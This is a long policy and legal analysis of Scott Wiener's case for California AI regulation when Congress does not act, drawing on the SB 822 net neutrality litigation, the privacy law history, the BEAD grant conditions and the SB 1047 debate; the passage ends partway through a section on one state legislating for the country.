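# Scott Wiener on state and federal AI regulation, and the net neutrality precedent

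## Wiener's case for state action when Congress does not act

Scott Wiener is a California Democrat who has written several of the best-known state technology laws in the United States. He is a lawyer and former member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, and has served in the California State Senate since December 2016. There he wrote SB 822, the 2018 net neutrality law that bars internet providers in California from blocking lawful traffic, slowing it or charging to prioritize it. He later wrote two bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the second, a narrower transparency law called SB 53, in September 2025. In November 2026 Wiener won the House seat that Nancy Pelosi is leaving, defeating Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters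 elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). He takes office on January 3, 2027.

Wiener has defended all three bills with much the same argument, that a national law would be better but California must write its own when Congress does not. A few rules of constitutional law determine how far a state can act on that argument.

### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, which is known as preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, distinguishes several kinds. In express preemption, the plainest kind, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something, as it did in 1978 for airline rates, routes and services. Congress can also preempt state law by implication. Under field preemption, a court finds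 federal regulation so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that there is no room for state rules, as in nuclear safety. Under conflict preemption, a court sets aside a state law because nobody could obey both it and the federal law, or because it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

States start with some advantage in these disputes. They hold the police power, a general power to protect public health, safety and welfare, and the Supreme Court has often presumed that Congress did not mean to displace it. But the Court has applied that presumption unevenly, and several appeals courts no longer use it when a statute contains an explicit preemption clause.

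Preemption also requires an act of Congress, or at least its authorization. A president's preference for light regulation does not displace state law by itself, as a contributor to the Harvard Law Review's blog pointed out. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Congress cannot simply order states out of a field, because the Supreme Court requires it to regulate the private actors in that field as well.

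When Congress does regulate, it can set a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which forbids states to go further. ChangeLab Solutions gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since states may adopt stricter water standards than the federal ones. Much of the dispute over AI regulation is about this difference, because a weak federal ceiling could leave Californians with less protection than they would have with no federal law.

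Even where Congress has passed no law, the dormant Commerce Clause limits what states can do. Courts have read this rule into Congress's constitutional power over commerce among the states, and it bars state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it unduly. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for an industry group, applies the rule to state AI laws. In the leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers elsewhere raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. The R Street Institute's *Congress should lead on AI policy, not the states* argues that AI touches interstate commerce and speech far more than farm goods do, so some state AI laws may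 fail even though the pork law survived.

### The argument in premises

Pieced together from his interviews and letters since 2024, Wiener's argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A strong national law would be best.
2. Congress has not passed one and is unlikely to do so soon.
3. The risks will not wait.
4. California has the legal authority, the market size and the industry.
5. California has stepped in for Congress before, on net neutrality and data privacy.
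6. So California should act now.

Wiener would prefer a federal law on AI safety. Most of his opponents would agree, at least as he put it in 2024, when KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, quoted him as wishing for "one unified, federal law." In May 2026 he told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that an ideal world would have a federal privacy law, a federal approach to social media and federal AI standards. But in October 2025, on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast hosted by two legal scholars, he warned against a watered-down federal statute that also blocked the states (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026) reports that he recommended SB 53 as a good national standard, though not as the only one.

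So Wiener wants a federal floor. A strictly "unified" law, with the same rules everywhere, would also have to be a ceiling, so the 2024 wording is slightly at odds with the later remarks. Someone who wants uniformity for its own sake agrees with him less than premise 1 suggests.

### Congress's record on technology

The argument depends mainly on the second premise, because without it the first would be a reason to wait. Wiener stated the second premise most sharply in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), his August 11 letter to Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in the House who had written to him opposing the bill. He called federal action on technology regulation "limited at best". Apart from banning TikTok, he wrote, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". He named data privacy, harms from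 social media, and net neutrality as gaps. California had legislated on all three, he argued, and given the pace of AI it now had a duty to use its authority again.

Wiener's sentence about floppy disks is wrong if taken literally, though not every law that seems to refute it does. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from children under 13. Personal computers still commonly came with floppy drives in 1998, so the law's date is consistent with Wiener's claim. Its content weakens the claim slightly, because it shows that Congress has passed a data privacy law, though not a general one.

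FOSTA, the 2018 federal law against online sex trafficking, is harder to reconcile with Wiener's argument about congressional inaction, because it regulated online platforms in the same year that California passed SB 822. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields websites from most liability for what their users post, and it overrides inconsistent state law. FOSTA created an exception for sex trafficking and the promotion of prostitution, which exposed platforms to some state prosecutions and private lawsuits. Craigslist took down its American personal ads within days of the Senate vote.

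The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which put roughly $52 billion into semiconductor manufacturing and research, is major technology legislation by any ordinary use of the words. Wiener can fairly answer that he was writing about regulation, and that this law mostly pays companies, though with conditions. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them once a victim asks. It came after Wiener's letter to Lofgren, so it doesn't count against what he wrote there, though it would if he repeated the claim unchanged. He softened the claim when he talked to Frazier and Rozenshtein five months after the act became law, saying there had been no significant tech regulation since about the 1990s but granting that Congress had "done some things".

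A narrower version of the claim holds up: since the late 1990s, Congress has passed no general statute on how technology companies handle adults' data, carry internet traffic or design their platforms. It has passed laws against particular harms that hardly anyone defends, a law against one foreign-owned app, and subsidies. In March 2026, Ropes & Gray's *Examining the landscape and limitations of the federal push* (2026) reported that 38 states had adopted new AI laws in 2025 and that there was still no significant federal legislation.

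That is enough to support premise 2 as a description of the past, but the premise is less certain as a forecast. The statutes Congress did pass suggest that it acts when a harm is specific and has identifiable victims, and sometimes only after an accident. Fu and Phillips-Robins trace the creation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly to a fatal reactor accident in Idaho in 1961 and a partial meltdown in Michigan in 1966. If AI follows that course, federal law will come after a disaster. This supports Wiener's case, since his AI bills are meant to prevent the first disaster.

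In early 2024 it was reasonable to assume that Congress was unlikely to regulate AI soon, but that premise may no longer hold. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (September 2026), McDaniel found lawmakers more willing to regulate, though perhaps not quickly. After the November election, Pho described a Democratic majority that appeared ready to regulate AI nationally for the first time, in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* (2026). Wiener called himself only "cautiously optimistic" in an interview summarized in Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026).

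### Urgency, authority and size

Wiener's worry about delay goes back to a series of dinners and salons in San Francisco, where people from AI labs and startups told him that safety depended on non-binding promises. Their fears included cyberattacks, bioweapons and models that go rogue, according to Mission Local. Lotz (2026), in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*, reported that Wiener said at an Axios event on December 3, 2026 that "we are running out of time" and that the country could not take a year or two to work out an answer.

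But urgency favors whichever legislature can act first, not states in particular. In 2024 and 2025 that was plainly California's. Wiener is now asking Congress to pass measures within its first 100 days, including a cap on the computing power used for AI research and training, and a block on recursive self-improvement (AI systems that improve themselves) until strong guardrails exist.

Wiener bases his claim of authority on the police power, under which a company that does business in California has to follow the state's rules for protecting its residents, wherever the company's offices are. In the letter to Lofgren, he added that a developer could escape SB 1047 only by doing no business in the world's fifth largest economy. Frazier asked why California should write AI rules with national effects when it objects to other states trying to apply their abortion laws beyond their borders. Wiener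 answered that imprisoning someone from another state for helping with an abortion is very different from setting conditions for companies that sell to Californians. That distinction holds up reasonably well for rules on selling a product, but less well for rules on training a model, because a company trains one model for everybody. Asked whether the Commerce Clause might at some point bar such state rules even without an act of Congress, Wiener said "maybe".

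Rozenshtein, the other host, accepted the legal case but doubted the policy. He said that how a lab builds its next frontier model affects Minnesotans as much as Californians, and it seemed to him an accident that the labs were in California. He asked whether this wasn't a job for Congress. Fu and Phillips-Robins similarly consider model development the strongest candidate for federal rules, because it is a national market with large economies of scale, though as of September 2025 they had not yet seen damaging conflict between state laws.

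Wiener replied that a state so dominant in AI should also lead on its safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are a short drive south. But his legal theory does not depend on that dominance. If doing business in a state is enough for the state to regulate a company, Texas or New York could write the same law. The local industry gives California knowledge, and constituents who stop their senator on the street to talk about AI. Those are reasons to expect a better bill from California, but they do not resolve Rozenshtein's question about who should decide for the whole country.

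Wiener invokes the fifth premise most readily. He told Albergotti (2024), in *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI* for the news site Semafor, that the federal government had failed on net neutrality and then on data privacy, and that both times "we stepped in". He gave President Biden credit for an executive order on AI safety, but an order has limits, and without a statute nobody could be sure that its standards would be binding.

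### Whether state laws move Congress

Wiener often argues both that states may act while Congress does not and that state action brings a federal law closer. When Albergotti asked him whether California would become the de facto federal regulator, Wiener said he would call it California protecting its residents. He added that, because of its size, California sets a standard for other states and, he hoped, eventually for the federal government.

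The first claim concerns legal power and fairness, and it can be true even if Congress never passes anything. Rozenshtein, who would rather see Congress regulate frontier development, conceded the point about legal power. Wiener argued the point about fairness in a February 2026 speech in Washington, where he called it "absurd" for Congress to do nothing and also forbid the states to act.

The second claim is causal, and some historical evidence supports it. California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that carmakers opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case, and called for national standards only once New York and Pennsylvania were considering their own rules. Congress authorized federal standards in 1965 and overrode state standards in 1967, allowing only California to seek a waiver. In the late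 1980s, a wave of state bills on food labels led manufacturers to ask Congress for a single law. Congress passed one with tough rules that states could enforce but not change. Vermont's law on labels for genetically modified food took effect in 2016. Less than a month later, President Obama signed a federal law that barred such state requirements and replaced them with a far weaker standard.

State laws can lead Congress to act, but each time the federal law displaced most of the state rules that had prompted it. In the Vermont case, consumers who wanted the labels ended up with less than the state law had given them. If state AI laws also lead Congress to act, California may lose the power to regulate AI that Wiener defends.

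Industry went to Congress in these cases because state rules were multiplying or about to. Wiener agrees that a patchwork of 50 regimes is not ideal, and wants states to work together on consistent laws. Consistent laws would be easier on companies, but they would also remove much of the pressure that once led carmakers to go to Congress.

Wiener's own precedents are the most awkward evidence for his case. To show how paralyzed Congress was, he told Frazier and Rozenshtein that California had passed its net neutrality and privacy laws in 2018 and that there was still no federal version of either in 2025. This is good evidence for premise 2, but it also means that both California laws stood for seven years and no federal law followed.

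## The net neutrality and privacy laws he cites as precedents

California passed both of the laws that Wiener cites in 2018. SB 822 restored net neutrality rules that a federal agency had written and then repealed. There was no general federal privacy rule when legislators passed the California Consumer Privacy Act, which they did mainly to avoid a ballot measure. SB 822 is the harder test of Wiener's argument because the federal government has twice tried to stop California from enforcing it, first in court and more recently through the terms of a grant.

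### The federal rules and their repeal

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates communications under a 1934 statute, and its power over internet providers depends on how the law classifies their service. Providers of a "telecommunications service" are common carriers, like telephone companies, and the FCC can require them to treat all traffic alike. The FCC has little authority over providers of an "information service". In 2014 a federal appeals court threw out most of an earlier set of net neutrality rules because the FCC had imposed common-carrier duties on companies whose service it still classified as an information service.

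In February 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service. It then prohibited providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic and from selling priority, and it added a general standard against unreasonable interference with users.

In December 2017, under a chairman chosen by President Trump, FCC commissioners voted three to two to classify broadband as an information service again. They repealed the 2015 prohibitions and barred states from adopting the same rules or stricter ones.

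Congress came fairly close to settling the matter. In May 2018 the Senate voted to overturn the repeal, but the House never took a vote. In April 2019 a newly Democratic House passed a bill restoring the 2015 rules, and the Senate ignored it. Wiener's complaint about congressional inaction is accurate here, but federal regulators had deliberately created the gap he filled, and the providers later based their legal case on that fact.

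### What SB 822 forbids

Wiener introduced his bill on January 3, 2018, less than three weeks after the FCC's vote. It forbids internet providers in California to:

- block lawful content, applications or devices;
- slow lawful traffic on the basis of its content;
- take payment for giving some traffic priority;
- charge websites for access to the provider's own customers;
- exempt a service from customers' data caps in return for payment, or exempt some services of a given type but not their competitors.

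Exempting a service from a data cap is called zero-rating. SB 822 still lets a provider zero-rate a whole category, such as all video, if nobody pays for the exemption. The law firm Jones Day (2022) described SB 822 as essentially a codification of the FCC's 2015 rules, which is right for most of its provisions. But California went further on zero-rating, which the FCC had left to case-by-case judgment.

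AT&T, Comcast and their trade associations lobbied hard against the bill. In June 2018 an Assembly committee stripped out several of its main protections over Wiener's objections, and he got them back only after a public outcry and a deal with the committee's chairman. While the bill awaited its final votes, news broke that Verizon had throttled the mobile connection of Santa Clara County firefighters during the Mendocino Complex Fire. Stanford law professor Barbara van Schewick recounts in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (2026) that Verizon refused to restore full service unless the department bought a more expensive plan. The episode helped get the bill passed, according to a discussion published by Community Networks.

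It was a slightly awkward example, though, because Verizon had slowed everything the firefighters sent, and a rule against discriminating among kinds of traffic does not clearly prohibit that. In 2019 California passed a separate law against throttling first responders in emergencies.

### The courts and the power to preempt

Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 822 on September 30, 2018, and the US Justice Department sued California within hours. Four trade associations for cable, telephone and wireless companies filed their own suit days later. California agreed not to enforce the law until a court in Washington decided a challenge to the FCC's repeal.

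In that decision, *Mozilla v. FCC* (October 2019), the D.C. Circuit let most of the repeal stand but struck down the clause barring state rules. According to Jones Day's summary, the court reasoned that the FCC had given up its authority over broadband by reclassifying it, and so had also lost the authority to displace state laws.

The suits against California resumed in August 2020. The Justice Department dropped its case in February 2021, soon after President Biden took office, and later that month a federal district judge, John Mendez, refused the industry's request for an injunction. California could then enforce the law, about two and a half years after Brown signed it. AT&T and Verizon soon stopped exempting their own video apps from data caps, according to van Schewick. AT&T ended its program outside California too, saying that the internet does not recognize state borders. Customers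 in other states therefore lost a free service (or gained a fairer market) because of a law their own legislators had not voted on.

The trade associations appealed. In the Ninth Circuit's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), a three-judge panel upheld Mendez's ruling and rejected their main arguments.

The first was that SB 822 conflicted with federal policy. The associations argued that the FCC had deliberately chosen light regulation for broadband, and that California was undoing that decision. The judges answered that an agency's policy can override state law only where the agency has authority to regulate. While broadband was classified as a telecommunications service, the FCC could have made rules for it, and perhaps could also have decided that nobody should make any. Once the FCC reclassified broadband, it lost the power to impose net neutrality, so its preference for having no rules could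 not bind California.

The associations also relied on the Communications Act, which bars the FCC from treating information services as common carriers. The judges read this as a limit on the FCC, not on the states. They also rejected the argument that Congress had reserved all regulation of interstate communications to the federal government, since the statute leaves the states a role.

Under this reasoning, the more completely an agency disclaims authority over an industry, the less it can do to stop states from regulating it. This was a substantial victory for Wiener, but it depended on the wording of the Communications Act and on a choice the FCC had made under it, so it is narrower than a general rule that states may act when Congress does not.

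The ruling was also preliminary. Davis Wright Tremaine (2022), a law firm with a communications practice, noted that the district court had yet to make a final decision on the law's validity and that the associations had asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal. The Ninth Circuit declined, and the associations dropped the case in May 2022, so no court issued a final judgment on SB 822. The Congressional Research Service's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) points out that the ruling still binds federal courts in Washington and Oregon, which have their own net neutrality laws. In 2024, the Second Circuit used similar reasoning to uphold a New York law that requires providers to offer cheap plans to poor households.

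In April 2024, the FCC's Democratic majority reclassified broadband again and restored the national rules. It saw no reason to preempt California's law, SB 822, which it found broadly in line with its own rules, so for a short time the state law seemed likely to coexist with federal minimum standards. The Sixth Circuit suspended the new rules that August and struck them down on January 2, 2025. Six months before that decision, the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Sixth Circuit judges therefore interpreted the Communications Act for themselves and concluded that broadband is an information service.

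That was a defeat for net neutrality nationally, but it probably made SB 822 safer, because under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, an FCC that cannot regulate broadband cannot preempt state rules on it either. A national rule now has to come from Congress, unless the Supreme Court interprets the statute differently.

### The broadband money

The federal government can avoid the problem of preemption by attaching conditions to grants, because states agree to them. In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a roughly $42 billion program to connect places without fast internet. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, distributes the money. In the autumn of 2025 its head, Arielle Roth, announced that states taking BEAD funds would have to exempt participating providers from price regulation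 and net neutrality rules throughout the state, according to the Broadband Breakfast article *Roth*. The administration has since tried to use the same money against state AI laws.

The requirement became Condition 50 of the grant terms that NTIA (2025) issued that November. A state must promise not to enforce net neutrality rules, or rules on broadband rates and terms, against any company that receives BEAD money through it. The promise covers the company's affiliates and all its service in the state, including in areas BEAD does not fund. It lasts through the construction period of about four years and for ten years after the year in which the state closes out the company's grant, so critics call it a 14-year ban. Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, adds that the condition also covers laws California has not yet passed.

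NTIA argued that state rules deter investment and raise costs, and that a provider bearing those costs anywhere in a state is more likely to default on its BEAD projects. It cites studies of fiber investment in OECD countries, American telecom investment and the cost of regulation in general. They may be right, but none is about SB 822. That law had been enforceable for more than four years by then, so NTIA could have examined its effect on construction directly. NTIA also argued that because Congress had forbidden it to regulate broadband rates, letting states regulate them would contradict Congress's intent. This is much like the argument that failed in the Ninth Circuit, since it turns a limit on a federal agency into a limit on the states. It also applies only to rates, and a ban on blocking websites is not obviously a regulation of rates.

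States must copy the promise word for word into their contracts with providers. NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), a leaflet for those companies, calls the promise "an enforceable contractual right" and tells them not to sign agreements that omit it. If California later sued Comcast for blocking a website, Comcast could invoke its contract as a defense.

NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal* (2026) puts California's share at $1,415,047,585, to connect 270,571 homes, businesses and other locations. About 69% of the money is meant for Comcast, AT&T, Verizon, Amazon's satellite service and SpaceX's Starlink. By van Schewick's count, the condition would shield three of the state's four major home-internet providers and two of its three major wireless carriers.

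She urged Governor Newsom to challenge the condition in court before accepting the grant. Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Johnson (2026), in *California is poised to get $1.4 billion for broadband*, that the governor could stop state officials from signing until he had looked into it further. Public Knowledge also estimated that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040, more than ten times the grant. However, the group opposes the condition, and the dispute covers low-income internet plans as well as net neutrality.

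Johnson (2026) reported on November 3, in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, that California took the money but disputed the terms. The day before, California's Public Utilities Commission, which runs the state's program, had written to the federal government. In the letter, as summarized in the Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026), the commission maintained that accepting the award was not a promise to neglect its legal duties, and that it could not bind other California authorities that enforce the law. It would sign contracts with providers if and when the two sides had resolved their disagreements and other conditions were met.

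It also called the terms vague (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*). Vagueness matters legally because the Supreme Court has held since 1981 that conditions on federal grants bind a state only if they are unambiguous. But Condition 50 names and defines net neutrality, so at least on that point, California will struggle to show that it did not know what it was accepting. Its better argument may be that Congress never gave NTIA the power to impose such a condition.

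NTIA replied that the award's terms were the entire agreement. According to The Dispute Index, van Schewick judged that the letter preserves California's arguments without changing those terms.

SB 822 remains in force, and California can clearly enforce it against providers that take no BEAD money. Its power to enforce the law against Comcast, AT&T and Verizon is disputed. The ban on enforcement applies while a provider holds a BEAD grant from the state, and as of the November letter the commission was withholding the contracts that would award those grants. On that reading, nothing yet prevents California from enforcing the law against the three companies, but the construction money stays unspent while the disagreement lasts.

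New York also signed the federal terms, but its broadband office insisted that providers must follow all state laws, including its law on cheap plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners*. No court has yet decided whether a state can sign the terms and still require providers to follow all its laws.

The uncertainty may weaken SB 822 even if California eventually wins. Van Schewick argues that such laws work mostly through the threat of enforcement, and a company that expects immunity has less to fear. Wiener does not appear to have commented publicly on the deal, which became public on the day San Francisco elected him to Congress. The law he cites as a precedent has survived every legal challenge so far. California's need for federal money put it at risk, and his usual account of state authority does not address that.

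### The privacy law and the ballot box

When Wiener told Albergotti that "we stepped in" on privacy, "we" meant California, since the California Consumer Privacy Act was not his bill. Much of the credit for the act belongs to Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer who spent about $3 million to put a privacy initiative on the November 2018 ballot. He collected far more signatures than he needed, then offered to withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed an acceptable law by June 28, the withdrawal deadline. Legislators passed one that day with no votes against it, and Brown signed it within hours.

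Technology companies disliked the bill but had reason to prefer it to Mactaggart's initiative. The initiative would have made it easier for individuals to sue, and California legislators cannot easily amend a law that voters have adopted. The compromise bill let Californians find out what personal data a company holds about them, have it deleted and forbid its sale. It left most enforcement to the state's attorney general and allowed individuals to sue only over certain data breaches.

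The act took effect in January 2020. That November, voters approved a second Mactaggart initiative, Proposition 24, which added a right to correct data and limits on the use of sensitive information, and created a state privacy agency. It also made the law hard for the legislature to weaken, because any amendment must serve the law's purpose of protecting privacy.

Other states followed, slowly at first. Virginia passed a general privacy law in 2021, and by the end of 2024 eighteen states besides California had one, not counting a narrower law in Florida. Most copied Virginia's law, which is easier on business and gives individuals no right to sue. California showed that a state could pass a general privacy law, but most states didn't adopt its standard, which is some evidence against Wiener's hope that other states will take their standards from California.

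### Why no federal privacy law followed

In Congress, California's privacy law became an obstacle to a national one. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 had sponsors from both parties and cleared a House committee 53 to 2, with both votes against it coming from California Democrats. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws, although it preserved Californians' right to sue over data breaches and let the state's privacy agency enforce the federal rules. Anna Eshoo, one of the two Democrats who voted no, had proposed making the bill a minimum standard that states could exceed, but the committee rejected her proposal.

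That September, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, praised the committee's work but objected that the bill did not guarantee the same protections as California's own laws. She argued that states had to be able to respond to rapid changes in technology. Wiener takes almost exactly this position on AI, though Pelosi opposed his SB 1047 two years later. The House never voted on the privacy bill.

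Its supporters had a serious answer to her. The bill limited what data companies could collect, while California's law relied more on people opting out, and it prohibited discriminatory uses of data. People in states with no privacy law would have gained a great deal. Californians would probably have gained in some respects too, but they would have lost the power to pass stronger protections later, as usually happens under a federal ceiling.

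A second bipartisan bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, failed in 2024. Like the 2022 bill, it would have replaced most state laws, and California officials again objected. House Republican leaders objected for other reasons, and civil rights groups withdrew their support after its sponsors removed protections against discrimination. A committee canceled its vote on the bill minutes before the session was due to start. The 2022 bill had also faced opposition in the Senate from Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee responsible and thought its enforcement too weak. The dispute over preemption, which arose from California's own law, was therefore one of several reasons the bills failed.

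In February 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee formed a working group to try again to write a national privacy law, and asked the public how it should treat state laws. As of early December 2026 Congress had passed neither a general privacy law nor a net neutrality law, while California had given its residents protections in both areas. The privacy protections also gave the state's representatives a reason to vote against a national law, and they would have the same reason to oppose a federal AI law weaker than California's.

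## SB 1047 and the critics who wanted only federal rules

In 2024 several of the California Democrats who had defended their state's privacy law in Congress urged California not to adopt Wiener's AI safety bill. He had published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. Over the summer AI companies, investors and members of Congress publicly opposed it, and much of their case was that no state should write such a law.

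### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as costly modifications of those models. In June 2024, the computing threshold was roughly ten times the amount used to train any existing model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

The final text appears in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, write and publish a safety protocol, and be able to shut down the model and any copies under its control. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological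 or nuclear weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

The bill also required developers to hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve state regulations and guidance. The bill protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute.

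Wiener amended the bill several times. On August 2 Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, complained that executives would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury and that the shutdown duty extended to models a developer no longer controlled. Neither requirement is in the final text. But no amendment could satisfy critics who objected to a state writing the rules at all.

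### National security and competition with China

OpenAI made the fullest case for federal control. In an August 21 letter signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI (2024) argued that the weapons risks addressed by the bill were matters of national security. It said the people who understand those risks work largely in the defense and intelligence agencies, the National Security Council, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with its AI Safety Institute. Such experts are scarce, it argued, and states competing for them would weaken the federal effort. OpenAI added that decisions about releasing models openly also involve export controls and investment rules, which federal authorities handle, and that a single national policy would help the United States keep its lead over China.

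Wiener answered the same day. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024), he said that OpenAI "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill", and inferred that it found safety tests and a shutdown capability reasonable. Kwon attacked neither, but he did object to the bill's provisions giving the attorney general and the new board responsibility for weapons risks.

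Wiener also argued that testing could only strengthen national security. He cited endorsements from John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programs. Their support is good evidence for the tests, but OpenAI objected to who would supervise them. Wiener could have answered that objection by citing the bill, which required the state's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with those of NIST and the AI Safety Institute, reserved a board seat for a weapons expert, and did not apply where federal law preempted it. The concern about scarce experts remains, though a nine-member board would have drawn few of them from federal agencies.

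Wiener's better reply was that OpenAI wanted California to wait for a Congress that had not acted and probably would not. By that reasoning, he said, California would never have passed its privacy law. Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI supported, which would have given the AI Safety Institute congressional backing, widened access to research computing and funded AI education. As he described them, none would have required a company to test a model. Wiener noted in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended licensing to the US Senate in 2023. Kwon didn't mention that recommendation. He relied on voluntary commitments and on President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

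Kwon was willing to leave some subjects to the states, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. But he argued that the federal government should be the main regulator of AI, as it was of the telephone and the internet. The comparison was badly timed, because the Sixth Circuit had suspended the FCC's net neutrality rules earlier that month, leaving Californians to rely on SB 822.

### Standards that were still being written

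Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, thought the bill premature. In her letter of August 7, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she argued that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that, without standardized evaluations, a developer could not confidently confirm whether a model might cause a critical harm. Yet the bill, as she read it, required companies to follow NIST and industry guidance that did not exist, and based their liability on that guidance.

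Wiener replied that NIST had published detailed draft guidance in July, and that the largest developers had already made similar commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. Because the bill referred to outside standards instead of setting its own, its requirements could change as the field developed. He wrote that legislators who insisted on completely clear standards before acting would never legislate.

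Judging by the final text, Wiener had the stronger legal argument. The bill required developers to "consider" guidance and industry best practices, not follow them. Supporters of the bill made the same correction in *Setting the Record Straight*. The developers' duty was to take reasonable care, a standard courts have long applied to industries that lack a complete set of rules. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court could compare the developer's safety protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

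Lofgren's doubt about the tests themselves is harder to dismiss. If nobody can test reliably for the ability to help build a bioweapon, a company could match its competitors' precautions and still release a dangerous model. Companies' promises to run tests don't show that the tests work. But a federal law would face the same difficulty, so this is an argument for delay or modest rules everywhere and does little to show that California in particular should hold back. Wiener's "never" was an exaggeration, since standards do mature and Lofgren had asked for further study, though she did not say how much scientific agreement would be enough.

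She also complained that the bill neglected harms already happening, including deepfakes and discrimination. Wiener listed nine other bills on such subjects that California was considering, and explained that its legislators usually take up issues one at a time. (This complaint sits oddly with a federal-only position, since it implies that California should have been regulating AI, only for different harms.)

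### The patchwork and the exodus

OpenAI also warned of a patchwork of state laws. The warning was a prediction, since Kwon named no law that conflicted with SB 1047 and no other state had yet passed a law on frontier AI safety. Wiener did not address the warning in his letter to Lofgren or his press release.

Wiener did address the claim that companies would leave California. Kwon predicted that engineers would leave. Lofgren thought companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California, and noted that Meta had recently withheld advanced models from Europe because of the rules there. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that HP and Tesla had already moved their headquarters to Texas.

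Wiener answered that the technology industry had predicted the same exodus over the privacy law, and it never came. Andreessen Horowitz's examples do little to undermine this. According to the headline of one news story it cites, Hewlett Packard Enterprise moved to save costs and recruit talent. Wiener also repeated that the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they were based, so moving would be pointless.

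That is a good answer to the fear of relocation, but not to Lofgren's other prediction, that companies would keep models out of California. It may even make that outcome more likely, since giving up the market becomes the only way to avoid the rules. Meta had been willing to withhold models from the European Union, a much larger market. OpenAI could hardly refuse to sell its products in its home city, but a developer based elsewhere, or one that gives its models away, would have less to lose.

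The bill also wasn't limited to developers who did business in California, a drafting gap that Andreessen Horowitz noticed. The final text still defined a developer simply as someone who trains a covered model. The firm argued that companies could escape the bill by leaving the state, because courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders. Wiener assumed that the bill would reach any developer serving Californians. He may have been right, but the bill did not state that condition, and no court ever had to decide the question.

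The firm also claimed that the bill would violate the dormant Commerce Clause because it would heavily burden interstate commerce and its benefits to California were "essentially nil". It reasoned that federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. But those laws punish the attacker, while SB 1047 was meant to make developers take precautions before anyone attacked, so its benefits were uncertain but not nil.

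### One state legislating for the country

Wiener stressed how far the bill reached, which strengthened an objection that the podcast host, Rozenshtein, later raised with him. Rozenshtein argued that rules for building frontier models affect the whole country. People in the other 49 states could not vote for the legislators who set those rules.

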